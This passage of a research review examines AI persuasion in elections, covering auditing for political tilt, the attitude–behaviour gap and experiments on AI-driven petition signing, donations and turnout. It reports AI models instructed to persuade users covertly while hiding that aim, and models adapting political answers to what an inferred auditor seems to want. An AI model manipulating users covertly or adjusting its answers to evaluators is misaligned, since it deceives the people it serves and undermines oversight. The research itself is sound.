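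The researchers also had the assistant argue against whatever each person believed. A real company would more likely push everyone the same way and could choose a message that was easy to bring up in conversation. Opponents of basic income, who received arguments for it, encountered the topic in 3.0 conversations on average, and the effect on them was 0.057 SD. Supporters, who received arguments against it, encountered the topic in 1.8 conversations, and the effect was 0.022 SD. Supporters were easier to persuade in the overt conversations, so the larger covert effect among opponents may come from how often the assistant managed to raise the subject.

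The biggest gap in the evidence is about people who raise politics themselves. Only 0.74% of the conversations on the platform during the eight weeks were about the midterm elections, and the assistant was not instructed to slant its answers in them. When a voter asks what a ballot measure would do, an assistant can slant its explanation without waiting for an opening, and the explanation looks like an ordinary answer. Fisher and colleagues' participants asked about covenant marriage in much the same way, and biased answers did change their opinions. A field experiment that slanted answers to voters' own questions would show whether this also happens outside the laboratory, but it would be hard to justify ethically during a real campaign.

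### How outsiders could detect a tilt

Covert persuasion has to appear in what an assistant writes, so outsiders can look for it. Going by the field experiment's figures, an auditor who held 1,000 everyday conversations with the covert assistant would find about 19 that argued its assigned side, compared with fewer than one from the unmodified assistant. But the auditor wouldn't know in advance to look for basic income, so they would have to compare answers on a great many subjects.

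Before their experiment with voters, Potter and colleagues asked 18 models matched questions about the good and bad effects of Biden's and Trump's policies on 45 topics. The models refused 35.6% of questions about the negative effects of Biden's policies and 16.9% of those about Trump's. When they answered, they wrote more about the benefits of Biden's policies than about the benefits of Trump's.

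A difference in an assistant's answers about two candidates does not prove that it is unfair, because one candidate may have the worse record, so auditors need a benchmark. Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, ask models how they would vote on real parliamentary motions and compare the results with the votes of actual parties. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, used automated accounts to put about 4,360 election queries to four search engines and two language models. They compared how often the answers mentioned each party with polls, past results and media coverage. The language models were more balanced than the search engines, but the study found some evidence that they mentioned far-right and Green parties too often.

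None of these comparisons settles what a balanced answer would be, and overall scores can hide a tilt on individual topics. Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and found that many models looked moderate only because strongly liberal answers on some topics offset strongly conservative answers on others. An audit that reported one score per model would miss a company that tilted its model's answers on a single topic.

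#### When the assistant adapts to the auditor

Models' political answers also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six models standard political questionnaires and varied only how the questioner described themselves. All six leaned left by default, but gave right-of-centre answers when the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican. When asked to identify the default questioner, the models named an auditor, researcher or academic, and 75% of the time they predicted that this person wanted the answer associated with Democrats. Part of the leftward lean that audits find may therefore come from models matching their answers to what researchers seem to want.

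To get around this, auditors can pose as many different users and ask the kinds of questions they would ask. They also need to test the product that the public uses. The Decoder reports that a version of Grok for businesses, without the instructions xAI had added for X, gave much more neutral answers to the Times' questions than the public version, so an audit of the business version alone would have missed the tilt.

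Auditors can avoid some of the argument about neutrality by comparing an assistant's answers with its own earlier ones. If it suddenly begins to answer the same everyday questions with political remarks, they can ask the company why. Ordinary updates also change a model's answers, so a shift warrants investigation but doesn't prove intent. Public system prompts can help investigators. xAI has posted Grok's on the software-sharing site GitHub, as The Decoder (2025) notes, and the Times used past prompts to recreate earlier versions of the chatbot. But a company could produce the same tilt through post-training without changing the published prompt, so auditors would still have to test the answers.

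## The difference between changing attitudes and changing behaviour

Most experiments on AI persuasion ask people what they think or how they plan to vote, but election results depend on the votes they cast. Someone may tell a researcher that they now support a candidate and then not vote. People may also vote because a neighbour offered them a lift, even though their opinions haven't changed.

### From a belief to a vote

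Suppose a voter reads in a chatbot's reply that a candidate for governor would keep the local hospital open. If she accepts this, she has a new belief, or view about what is true. She may then like the candidate more. This is a change in her attitude, which is her favourable or unfavourable view of a person, policy or group. If she decides to vote for the candidate, she has formed an intention, which is a plan to do a particular thing. Her behaviour is what she actually does on election day.

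The attempt to persuade Ruth can fail at any stage. She may believe the claim about the hospital and still dislike the candidate's tax plans, or like the candidate and still prefer the opponent. She may also intend to vote but be unable to because she has to work a double shift.

*The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) traces intentions to three things: what people expect an act to achieve, whether people they respect would approve, and whether they think they can do it. Ruth's opinion of the candidate mainly affects the first. Even if she likes the candidate, she may not intend to vote, because she thinks one vote makes no difference or knows nobody who votes in state elections. A general attitude, such as liking a candidate, is therefore a poor guide to any single act. Asking Ruth how she feels about voting on Tuesday is a better way to predict whether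 she will.

A message can therefore have four outcomes:

| | Behaviour changes | Behaviour stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Attitude changes** | Ruth comes to prefer the candidate and switches her vote | Ruth comes to prefer the candidate but doesn't get to the polls |
| **Attitude stays the same** | Ruth already preferred the candidate, and a reminder gets her to vote | Ruth ignores the message |

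A survey about attitudes counts everyone whose attitude changed (the top row), but only changes in voting behaviour (the left-hand column) can change the election result. The top right cell also includes people whose attitudes changed too little to affect their choice.

### How often people do what they say

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time when prejudice against Chinese people was widespread. Of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited, only one turned them away. Six months later LaPiere wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and 92% of the 128 that replied said no.

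The comparison has obvious flaws. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who had served the couple, and the couple had arrived with a white companion. The psychologist Donald Campbell doubted that there was any real inconsistency. It is harder to refuse guests to their faces than by letter, so a mildly prejudiced manager might refuse them by letter but serve them in person. By the same reasoning, a person who mildly favours a candidate might say they will vote and then not bother.

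Campbell's explanation doesn't cover every case. Ajzen and colleagues describe an experiment in which some people agreed to give money to a scholarship fund when the question was hypothetical, but refused when they would really have to pay. Their attitudes towards giving were no less favourable than those of people who agreed both times.

Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that readers have misunderstood LaPiere, who was warning about questionnaires. On their reading, an attitude is a tendency to act in a certain way, and his letter failed to measure it. If they are right, part of the apparent gap between attitudes and behaviour in AI experiments could be a gap between attitudes and survey answers.

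By 1969 dozens of studies had compared attitudes with behaviour, and the psychologist Allan Wicker found that the correlation was rarely above 0.30 and often near zero. He more or less proposed abandoning the concept of attitudes. Kraus's *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* later pooled 88 studies and found a stronger average correlation of 0.38, which means that attitudes accounted for about 14% of the variation in behaviour (0.38 squared).

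Attitudes predicted behaviour better when people were certain of them, had held them steadily, could recall them easily or had formed them from direct experience. In the 1984 presidential election, attitudes towards Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale predicted votes better among people who had answered the attitude questions quickly. An opinion that someone has taken from a nine-minute conversation with a chatbot is new and second-hand, so it may well be less likely to lead to action than an older one.

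#### When intentions change

Intentions predict behaviour better than attitudes do. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behaviour across 422 studies. But this doesn't show how much changing a person's intentions changes their behaviour, because people who intend to exercise, for example, may differ in many other ways from people who don't. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments that succeeded in changing intentions. Intentions changed by an average of 0.66 SD and behaviour by 0.36 SD, a little over half as much. That ratio can't be applied directly to voting, but it is a reason to expect a chatbot to change how people say they will vote more than how they actually vote.

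Most of the gap between intentions and behaviour comes from people who mean to act and don't. In the studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening that Prestwich et al. (2015) describe, a median of 47% of people who intended to act did not, while only 7% of those who did not intend to act did so anyway. If voting is similar, people who tell a campaign they won't vote are much more likely to do as they say than people who tell it they will.

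The gap between intention and behaviour also grows with time. In research on condom use, the correlation between the two was 0.60 after one month and 0.12 after a year. This is separate from the fading of attitudes that researchers have found in AI experiments, because a person can keep an opinion and still lose the resolve to act on it.

### Why people don't follow through

Forgetting accounts for a surprisingly large part of the gap between what people intend to do and what they do. Sheeran and Webb describe a laboratory study in which 8% of young, healthy participants forgot to do something they had intended to do only five seconds earlier. When the researchers divided participants' attention, 24% forgot. Polling day is easier to remember than a laboratory task, but the deadline for registering or asking for a postal ballot can pass weeks earlier, when few people are thinking about the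 election.

People who miss such a deadline also can't vote, whatever they think of the candidates. Others miss their chance because of a shift at work, a sick child or a long queue. Voting takes time and effort even when nothing goes wrong, and people are more likely to act on intentions that are easy to carry out. Sheeran and Webb also note that the link between intention and behaviour varies with income and social position. Persuasion may therefore produce fewer votes among poorer people, even if they are just as easy to persuade.

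Habit makes new intentions especially hard to act on. Someone who has skipped every local election for twenty years has an election-day routine that doesn't include voting, and a lifelong party voter may mark the usual party all the way down the ballot without thinking.

Social pressure can also keep people from acting on an opinion. Someone who privately disagrees with their family can vote as they like because the ballot is secret, but they may avoid signing a petition, putting up a poster or arguing for their candidate at dinner. A chatbot could therefore change the vote of someone who would never admit in public that they had switched.

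Some of these obstacles are easy to reduce. Asking people when, where and how they will do something makes them much more likely to do it. According to Ajzen and colleagues, such plans improved people's success in reaching their goals by 0.65 SD across 94 samples. A plan may help people remember, or stating one may feel like a commitment. A chatbot can ask Ruth how she will get to the polls as easily as it can talk about the hospital.

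### How letters raised turnout without arguing for anyone

The clearest evidence that behaviour can change without persuasion comes from *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (Gerber, Green and Larimer, 2008), a field experiment covering 180,002 Michigan households before the August 2006 primary. Eleven days before the vote, the researchers mailed one of four letters to each of about 80,000 randomly chosen households and nothing to the other 99,999. All four letters urged people to do their civic duty and vote, but they differed in how much pressure they added.

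| What the letter contained besides the appeal to vote | Rise in turnout |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 pp |
| Notice that researchers were studying who voted | 2.5 pp |
| Voting records of everyone in the household | 4.9 pp |
| Voting records of the household and its neighbours | 8.1 pp |

The last two letters also warned that the researchers would tell people afterwards who had voted. The threat was credible because American voting records are public and show whether a person voted, though not for whom. The researchers used the same records to measure turnout.

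Turnout was 29.7% among people who received no letter, so the neighbours letter raised it by more than a quarter. None of the letters contained a reason to prefer any candidate. Some recipients may have begun to feel more strongly about voting itself, which can't be seen in turnout records, but the plain appeal to duty accounts for only 1.8 of the 8.1 points. Most of the rest must have come from the prospect of other people finding out whether they had voted. In Ajzen and colleagues' terms, the letter changed what people thought others expected of them.

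*Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, reports that the neighbours letter cost $1.93 per extra vote, compared with about $20 for canvassing and more than $35 for phone calls. Recipients were still more likely to vote in three later elections, though not in the November 2008 presidential election. Many also rang the number on the letter to ask for no more mail.

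#### The same tactic in a bigger election

The Michigan primary was a low-profile election with few competitive races. *Social Pressure and Voting* (Rogers, Green et al., 2017) tested a very similar letter in June 2012, when Wisconsin voted on whether to remove its Republican governor, Scott Walker. A progressive group identified 664,020 likely supporters of Walker's opponent and mailed the letter to a random 95% of them.

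Turnout rose by only 1.0 pp. About two thirds of the people who received no letter voted, and many participants were almost certain to vote from the start. The letter made no real difference to people with more than an 80% chance of voting, but it raised turnout by 3.6 pp among those with a 40% to 60% chance. That is still less than half the Michigan effect, so choosing different recipients would not have matched the Michigan result. The wording had also changed slightly, and the letters no longer included a promise to send an updated list.

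Half of the Wisconsin letters opened with an attack on Walker and half were nonpartisan. Both kinds raised turnout by about the same amount, which is more evidence that the argument didn't get people to the polls. The group received 2,162 messages in response, roughly one for every 300 households, and those that Rogers and colleagues could read were furious. A campaign that used AI to apply this kind of pressure in conversation might provoke a similar reaction, on top of the dislike people already express for AI outreach.

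### What researchers can't see

Ballots are secret so that nobody who bribes or threatens a voter can check whether the voter complied. This secrecy also means that no experiment on AI and elections can record whether a particular participant voted for Harris after talking to a chatbot, so researchers rely on substitute measures.

The easiest way to measure voting behaviour is to ask people how they will vote or how they did vote. Nearly all the results on chatbots and candidates rely on such answers, including the small increases in how likely some participants said they were to vote. But people like to give answers that make them look good, and most people think they ought to vote. Surveys after American elections regularly find higher turnout than official counts do, partly because voters are more willing than non-voters to answer surveys, and partly because some non-voters claim to have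 voted.

False claims of having voted bias an experiment's result little if they are equally common in both groups, but a conversation about the importance of an election could make them more common in the treatment group. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people vote, with or without the conversation. In the control group, 10 of the 40 non-voters claim to have voted, so reported turnout is 70%. In the treatment group, 14 of the 40 claim this, so reported turnout is 74%. The survey would show an effect of 4 pp even though the chatbot had not increased turnout.

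Official turnout records, which researchers can match to participants by name and address, solve that problem, but they don't show whom anyone voted for. Researchers can partly infer this by asking participants about their preferences before the experiment. If a message raises turnout among people who had already said they supported a candidate, most of the extra votes probably went to that candidate. This method is much less useful for detecting voters who switched candidates, because their turnout records look the same whether or not they switched.

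Precinct results, the totals from each small voting district, are the only substitute that includes real vote choices. A campaign can advertise in randomly chosen precincts and compare their results with those of the other precincts. But precinct results also differ for many other reasons. Suppose 100 precincts get a chatbot campaign and 100 do not. In the first group, 4% of voters talk to the chatbot and their support for the candidate rises by 5 pp, which adds 0.2 pp to the precinct's result (0.04 × 5). If precincts typically differ by 3 pp even after researchers adjust for past elections, the standard error of the comparison is 3 × √(1/100 + 1/100), about 0.42 pp. This is twice the size of the effect, so the experiment would almost certainly fail to detect it.

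### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

A campaign can gain votes by persuading people who would have voted for the other side, or by mobilising people who agree with it but might not vote. The two don't count equally. Suppose candidates A and B are tied at 500 votes each:

| What changes | Votes for A | Votes for B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| One B voter switches to A | 501 | 499 | 2 |
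| One A supporter votes instead of staying at home | 501 | 500 | 1 |
| One B voter stays at home | 500 | 499 | 1 |

Converting an opponent who is certain to vote adds twice as much to a candidate's lead as bringing out a supporter, because it adds a vote to one side and takes one from the other. If the opponent has a 50% chance of voting, converting them adds one vote to the lead on average, the same as bringing out one supporter.

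Mobilising can still be the better strategy if it is more than twice as easy as persuading. Taken at face value, Kalla and Broockman's estimate of one voter persuaded for every 800 contacted means that 100,000 contacts would win over 125 voters and add at most 250 votes to a candidate's lead. The Wisconsin letter produced one extra vote for every 95 sent, or about 1,050 per 100,000. Some of those voters may have backed the other side, but the letter would still add more to the lead if over about 62% of them supported the candidate (a split of roughly 650 to 400 adds 250). Ordinary get-out-the-vote mail has a much smaller effect. Rogers and colleagues cite an average of 0.16 percentage points, or about 160 extra voters per 100,000 letters.

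Mobilisation adds no votes from supporters who were going to vote anyway, which is why the Wisconsin letter had so little effect on regular voters. Campaigns also need to know who their supporters are, because a reminder sent to the wrong household brings out a vote for the opponent. Persuasion is limited by voters' loyalty to their party.

AI conversations seem to change attitudes and behaviour in different people. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, which used real petitions and donations, found that the conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but changed behaviour mainly among people who did. Supporters' already high attitude scores did not explain the difference. The pattern comes from exploratory analyses, so it needs confirmation. If it holds for elections, experiments that measure only attitudes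 will find little effect on committed supporters, even though they may be the people a chatbot can most easily persuade to act.

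## Experiments in which AI changed what people did

Because ballots are secret, some experiments measure actions that researchers can observe, such as signing a petition or donating money. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports the largest experiments of this kind on AI. Kobi Hackenburg, Luke Hewitt and colleagues ran two, in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 British adults in total.

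### Signing real petitions

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of eight real petitions from British campaign groups, on causes including nuclear disarmament, proportional representation, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Two of the eight petitions changed between the experiments. About four in five participants talked to a model, such as GPT-4.1, Grok 4 or Claude Opus 4.6, that was instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The rest talked to an AI about a non-political subject, such as recycling. Conversations lasted about seven minutes.

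Afterwards, everyone could sign the petition by opening its page, typing in their name and email address, agreeing to receive emails from the campaign group and clicking a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. They did not store the names, so they could not check for false ones.

| What people could do | Effect, September 2025 | Effect, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the petition | 12.8 pp | 19.7 pp |
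| Direct charity money to the group behind the petition | 11.3 pp | 6.1 pp |
| Donate part of their own bonus to the group | 4.9 pp of the bonus, about 8p | not measured |
| Click up to 100 times to raise money for the group | 2.3 clicks | not measured |

Faisal reports in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (2026) that the share of people who signed a petition rose from about 21% to about 40% in the March experiment. The effects on signing were similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages in earlier petition experiments, though those earlier experiments vary widely.

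The effects on money and effort were smaller. Participants could donate from bonuses of 50p to £4, and even those with at least £2 gave only 12p more after talking to the persuasive AI. The extra clicks came partly from the petition on child poverty, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when that petition was excluded. People may find it harder to give up money than an email address, but the AI was also trying to collect signatures, not donations.

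Better persuasion strategies can't fully explain the larger effect in March, although the researchers designed that experiment to test several. One set of instructions, which told the AI to argue with facts about the issue, appeared in both experiments, and its effect on signing rose from about 12 pp to 16 pp. The newer models and the two new petitions are both possible reasons for that rise.

### The best arguments did not win the most signatures

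Campaigns could use existing research on attitudes to design conversations that get people to act, if the conversations that change minds most also get the most people to sign a petition. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested this in September by comparing 15 versions of a conversation, which combined five models with three kinds of instructions. The correlation between a version's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero.

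In March they compared eight strategies and found a correlation of 0.18, which could be due to chance. Two strategies gave people information, one about the issue and the other about what one person's action could achieve. Others appealed to emotion, helped people plan when and how to sign, or told them they were the sort of person who acts on their values. Two more led people through increasingly specific commitments or asked them to imagine regretting having done nothing. In the last, the AI could mix all of these freely.

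The mixed strategy raised signing by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 21.2 points for the planning strategy and 20.6 for the commitments strategy. Facts about the issue changed attitudes the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. With about 1,000 people per strategy, two equally good strategies could easily end up 4 points apart by chance, so the order of the top three may not reflect a real difference. The 7.5-point gap between the mixed strategy and facts about the issue is less likely to be due to chance.

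The same pattern held for how much participants said they had learned. In September, the versions that scored highest on this measure also changed attitudes the most (a correlation of 0.87), but they did not collect more signatures (−0.15). The March figures were almost the same, at 0.85 and −0.16. Since the chatbots that make the most factual claims have usually been the best at changing attitudes, a developer could make a model better at changing attitudes without making it better at getting people to act.

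Facts alone still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, and in September they did about as well as the other instructions.

#### How much 15 versions and eight strategies can reveal

A correlation from so few data points is very imprecise. The usual way to calculate a rough 95% confidence interval is to convert the correlation *r* to a different scale, add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, and convert the two ends back:

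z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3)

In the September experiment (r = 0.05, n = 15), z is 0.05 and its standard error is 1 ÷ √12, or 0.29. The interval for z is −0.52 to 0.62, which converts to correlations of −0.47 to 0.55. In the March experiment (r = 0.18, n = 8), the interval for the correlation is −0.60 to 0.79. Combining the two experiments narrows the interval to about −0.37 to 0.51.

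These intervals rule out a near-perfect correlation between a strategy's effect on attitudes and the number of signatures it collects, but not a moderately strong one. A campaign might still collect somewhat more signatures by choosing a strategy for its effect on attitudes than by choosing one at random.

Chance also makes a real correlation look weaker. Each version in September had about 430 participants, so the standard error of its signing rate was about 2 percentage points. If the true effects of the versions varied by about the same amount, half of the variation in the results would be noise, and a true correlation of 0.7 would be measured as about 0.5. Noise was a smaller problem in the March experiment. The strategies differed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.002), and the test result implies that about two thirds of the variation in signing was real.

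The strategies still differed little in their effect on signing, with each raising it by between 16.2 and 23.7 pp. The correlation therefore measures only whether, among persuasive conversations, those that change minds more also get more signatures. It doesn't mean that attitudes and signing are unrelated. The conversations about recycling changed neither, and including them as a ninth strategy would raise the correlation considerably.

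The best evidence that people can act without changing their minds comes from comparing average effects across strategies, not from the correlation. The strategies raised support for the petition by between 0.02 and 0.25 SD, and some of these effects were not statistically significant. Yet even the strategy with the smallest effect on signing raised it by 16.2 percentage points. Some strategies must have got people to sign while barely changing the average opinion of the petition, much as the Michigan letters raised turnout without arguing for a candidate.

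#### Comparing strategies and comparing people

None of this shows that the people who changed their minds were no more likely to sign. That would be a correlation across people, whereas these correlations are across versions of the conversation. An invented example with 100 people in each group shows how the two can differ:

| | Conversation full of facts | Conversation about planning |
|---|---|---|
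| People whose attitude improves | 40, of whom 20 sign | 10, of whom 8 sign |
| Everyone else | 60, of whom 10 sign | 90, of whom 22 sign |
| Total signatures | 30 | 30 |

In both groups, people whose attitude improved are about three times as likely to sign as everyone else. But the factual conversation improves four times as many attitudes as the other and collects no more signatures. A campaign choosing between the two conversations needs the totals. The rows can help explain why a particular person signed, but they don't prove that the change of attitude caused the signature. A participant might have both changed their attitude and signed because they liked the AI.

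The correlation may be weak partly because the conversations increased signing mainly among supporters but changed attitudes mainly among everyone else. Supporters were those who had rated their agreement above 5 on a seven-point scale before the conversation. Someone who moves from 2 to 4 on that scale has changed their mind a lot but still has little reason to sign, while someone already at 6 may need only a little encouragement. A factual argument that works well on opponents would therefore change attitudes a lot but produce few signatures.

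Supporters in both groups had the same opportunity to sign, so something in the conversation made those in the treatment group more likely to do so.

### Raising money for a charity

The final part of the debating study by Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with professional fundraisers. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants chatted by text for about ten minutes with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, without being told which. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

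Compared with people who had discussed something non-political, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average (95% interval 1.5p to 11.6p) and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more (16.6p to 26.0p). The AI persuaded more people to donate than canvassers did, by 6 percentage points, but most of its lead came from larger gifts. Among donors, the average gift was 12.9p higher after talking to the AI.

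The AI raised about three times as much money as canvassers from this firm, a larger advantage than in the experiment on policy issues, where it changed attitudes slightly less than twice as much as they did. The two experiments had different subjects and instructions, though. In the fundraising experiment, the researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, a strategy they had already tested in the petition experiments. Canvassers usually talk to people in person, but here they had to type every message and could not paste in prepared text.

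Participants also rated the AI higher on every question about how the conversation had affected them, including how much it stirred their emotions and helped them plan to donate. Because the AI was rated higher on all of them, the ratings can't show which of these effects influenced donations. People who had just given away most of their bonus may have rated the conversation highly on everything.

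About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the new donations. A one-time gain may be enough for a charity, which keeps the original donations, but a campaign that talks to voters in September gains nothing if the effect has gone by November.

Many of the same researchers ran the petition and donation experiments, and they used the same survey website, so results from other groups are a useful check. The team does have plenty of experience. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants.

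### Evidence from other research groups

In Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues also measured behaviour. Participants either talked with Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of one-sided information cards, then had two chances to act on their views, one of which cost money.

| Subject | Act without payment | Act that put money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Agreeing to sign a petition: AI ahead of the cards | Donating from a bonus: no clear difference |
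| Personal finance | Asking to see an adviser: no clear difference | Investing a bonus: AI ahead of the cards |
| Health | Asking to see an adviser: no clear difference | Paying for a trial of a supplement: no clear difference |

The policy results resemble those from Britain, where the AI also had a larger effect on signatures than on donations. But the researchers invented the organisations behind these petitions and let people sign anonymously, so signing was a smaller commitment than in the British experiments.

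The way Akbulut and colleagues chose the petitions also complicates the result, because part of the increase in signing may be the change in opinion measured a second time. Each participant saw a petition that matched their opinion at the end, and a signature counted only if the petition agreed with the side the AI or the cards had argued for. Suppose half of people sign the petition they see. If the cards leave 50 of 100 people on the favoured side, 25 signatures count. If the AI leaves 60 on that side, 30 count, even though people are no more willing to act on their opinions.

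Differences between countries also suggest that a larger change in belief does not always bring more action. On policy and health, participants in India were more likely to commit themselves to an act than those in Britain and the United States, although their existing beliefs had strengthened less. Beliefs and behaviour also tended to change less after conversations with appeals to fear or guilt. The researchers did not randomise those appeals within a conversation, so the AI may have used them when a participant was already resisting.

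#### Choosing a book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied a choice between many options, which is in that respect closer to voting than being asked to sign something is. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book to receive, and had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4% picked a sponsored book, about what chance would produce. Of those who talked to a chatbot instructed to promote sponsored books, 61.2% did.

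When the chatbot also had to hide its aim, the share was 40.7%, and few of those people noticed which books it was promoting. A "Sponsored" label with a warning lowered the share only slightly, to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Participants could then swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The chatbot changed which book people chose without making them value it more. After participants learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points among those who had used a persuasive chatbot.

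People made a real choice of e-book with small stakes, and the experiment shows that a chatbot can redirect a decision people were going to make anyway. The closest political equivalent is probably a voter asking a chatbot about a judicial race with unfamiliar candidates. A presidential race is much less similar because voters may have lifelong loyalties that people choosing an unfamiliar e-book don't have.

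#### Beliefs that people did not pass on

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), almost 4,000 Americans each talked with an AI that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief, but only arguments against the theory had a large effect on the mock social media posts they wrote. Arguments for it had little effect on the posts.

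People may be reluctant to promote a conspiracy theory publicly even when they have started to believe it. The posts were mock ones, so they are weaker evidence about behaviour than signatures or donations. But here too, a study that measured only beliefs would have given the wrong impression of what people would do.

### How far a signature resembles a vote

Signing a petition is a political act, and in one way it is more demanding than casting a secret vote, because signers give their name to an organisation that will email them. In most other ways it was much easier, because participants were already at a screen, with the petition one click away and the conversation fresh in their minds. A voter has to remember the conversation for weeks, may have to queue, and will hear from the other side in the meantime. Nobody in the petition experiments argued against signing, and signing one petition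 did not mean giving up another. There were also many people left to persuade, because only about a fifth of the control group signed in March. In a presidential election, most of a candidate's firm supporters will vote whether or not a chatbot asks them to.

The 19.7 percentage point effect on signing is therefore a poor predictor of how a conversation would affect turnout. It better predicts actions people can complete during the conversation, such as registering online or requesting a postal ballot. A campaign's chatbot could send the link as soon as a supporter agrees. The registration or ballot request would stand even if the supporter's enthusiasm later faded, but they would still have to vote.

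### The missing turnout trial

No published trial appears to have used official voting records to test whether contact from a modern AI chatbot changes turnout. The closest experiments either used older technology or relied on people's own reports of whether they had voted.

Mann (2020), in *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?*, studied Resistbot, a political chatbot that predates the current generation of language models. A message reminding its users to vote, and telling them where and when, raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points in a 2019 election. Unpublished experiments from 2018 had found smaller effects. The 2019 result shows that a chatbot's message can get people to vote, but Resistbot's users had already chosen to use a political chatbot, and the message made no argument for voting.

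For *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave 1,463 Californians either the official voter guide or a chatbot that answered questions from it in October 2024. After election day, they asked participants whether and how they had voted on three ballot measures. The chatbot had no clear effect on whether or how people voted, though the estimates were imprecise. A large effect would have been surprising, because the chatbot was not trying to persuade anyone and both groups had the same official information.

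The chatbot changed what people did during the study. When participants could look into a point that mattered to their vote, those with the chatbot spent 80% longer on it, and they were 73% more likely to explore other ballot measures. They also did better on detailed questions about the measures, but that advantage had disappeared a week later, when they took a quiz without the chatbot.

Campaigns have used AI to contact more voters than any academic study has. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* describes a Wisconsin Supreme Court race in which a group aligned with the Democrats had an AI company text more than a million voters, starting over 10,000 conversations in under three weeks. The group's candidate won easily, but nobody can say whether the conversations helped, because there was no randomly chosen group of voters who received no texts.

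A simple trial would probably not have shown whether the conversations raised turnout. The Wisconsin figures imply that about 1% of the voters had a conversation. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reports similar figures from another company, where 5% to 10% of people reply and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts, or 0.5% to 2% of everyone texted. Suppose a campaign texts a random half of one million voters, 1% of them have a conversation, and each conversation makes a person 5 percentage points more likely to vote. Turnout in that half would rise by 0.05 percentage points. The standard error of the comparison would be about 0.1 percentage points, so the trial would almost certainly miss the effect.

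A better design would randomly assign voters after they reply, either to a conversation about voting or to a placebo conversation about something else, as Kalla and Broockman's canvassers did on the doorstep. With 5,000 people in each group, the standard error would be about 1 percentage point, so a 5-point effect would show up clearly in turnout records. The campaign would learn only about people who reply to political texts, but those are the people its chatbot can talk to.

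Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasion found in studies has not carried over to the real world. That may be right, and the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues supports it for hidden arguments about one policy. It is too early to say whether the claim holds for turnout, because a campaign's chatbot could already have raised turnout by a few points among the people it talked to without anyone having the data to detect it.

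## From changed minds to election results

A campaign's chatbot can win over some of the people it talks to and still leave an election result unchanged. Few voters may talk to it, some of those it persuades will return to their old view or stay at home, and the other candidate is campaigning too. One formula puts these losses together:

net votes = people targeted × share reached × effect on those reached × share that lasts × share that becomes votes − votes the other side gains

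- The people targeted are the voters a campaign tries to contact, or the users of an assistant that favours one side.
- The share reached is the proportion of them who receive the argument. For a campaign's chatbot, that means having a conversation with it.
- The effect on those reached is the rise in support among those people, written as a proportion, so 5 percentage points is 0.05. It already allows for people whom the argument put off.
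- The share that lasts is how much of that rise remains when people vote.
- The share that becomes votes is how much of the remaining rise shows up in the count.
- The other side's gains are the votes a rival wins through its own persuasion, including any voters it wins back.

The formula counts votes added to one candidate's total. The candidate's lead can grow by up to twice as much, because the rival may also lose the convert's vote. For mobilisation, the effect is a rise in turnout among supporters. If researchers measure that rise from official records, it already accounts for the two shares that follow.

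Doubling any of the first five terms doubles the votes gained, but some terms can grow far more than others. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay on online content, argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. AI fits this pattern so far. Newer chatbots moved opinion about 50% more than a campaign video, but an advertisement can reach half the electorate, while a campaign's chatbot may talk to 1% of it.

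### The price of a persuaded voter

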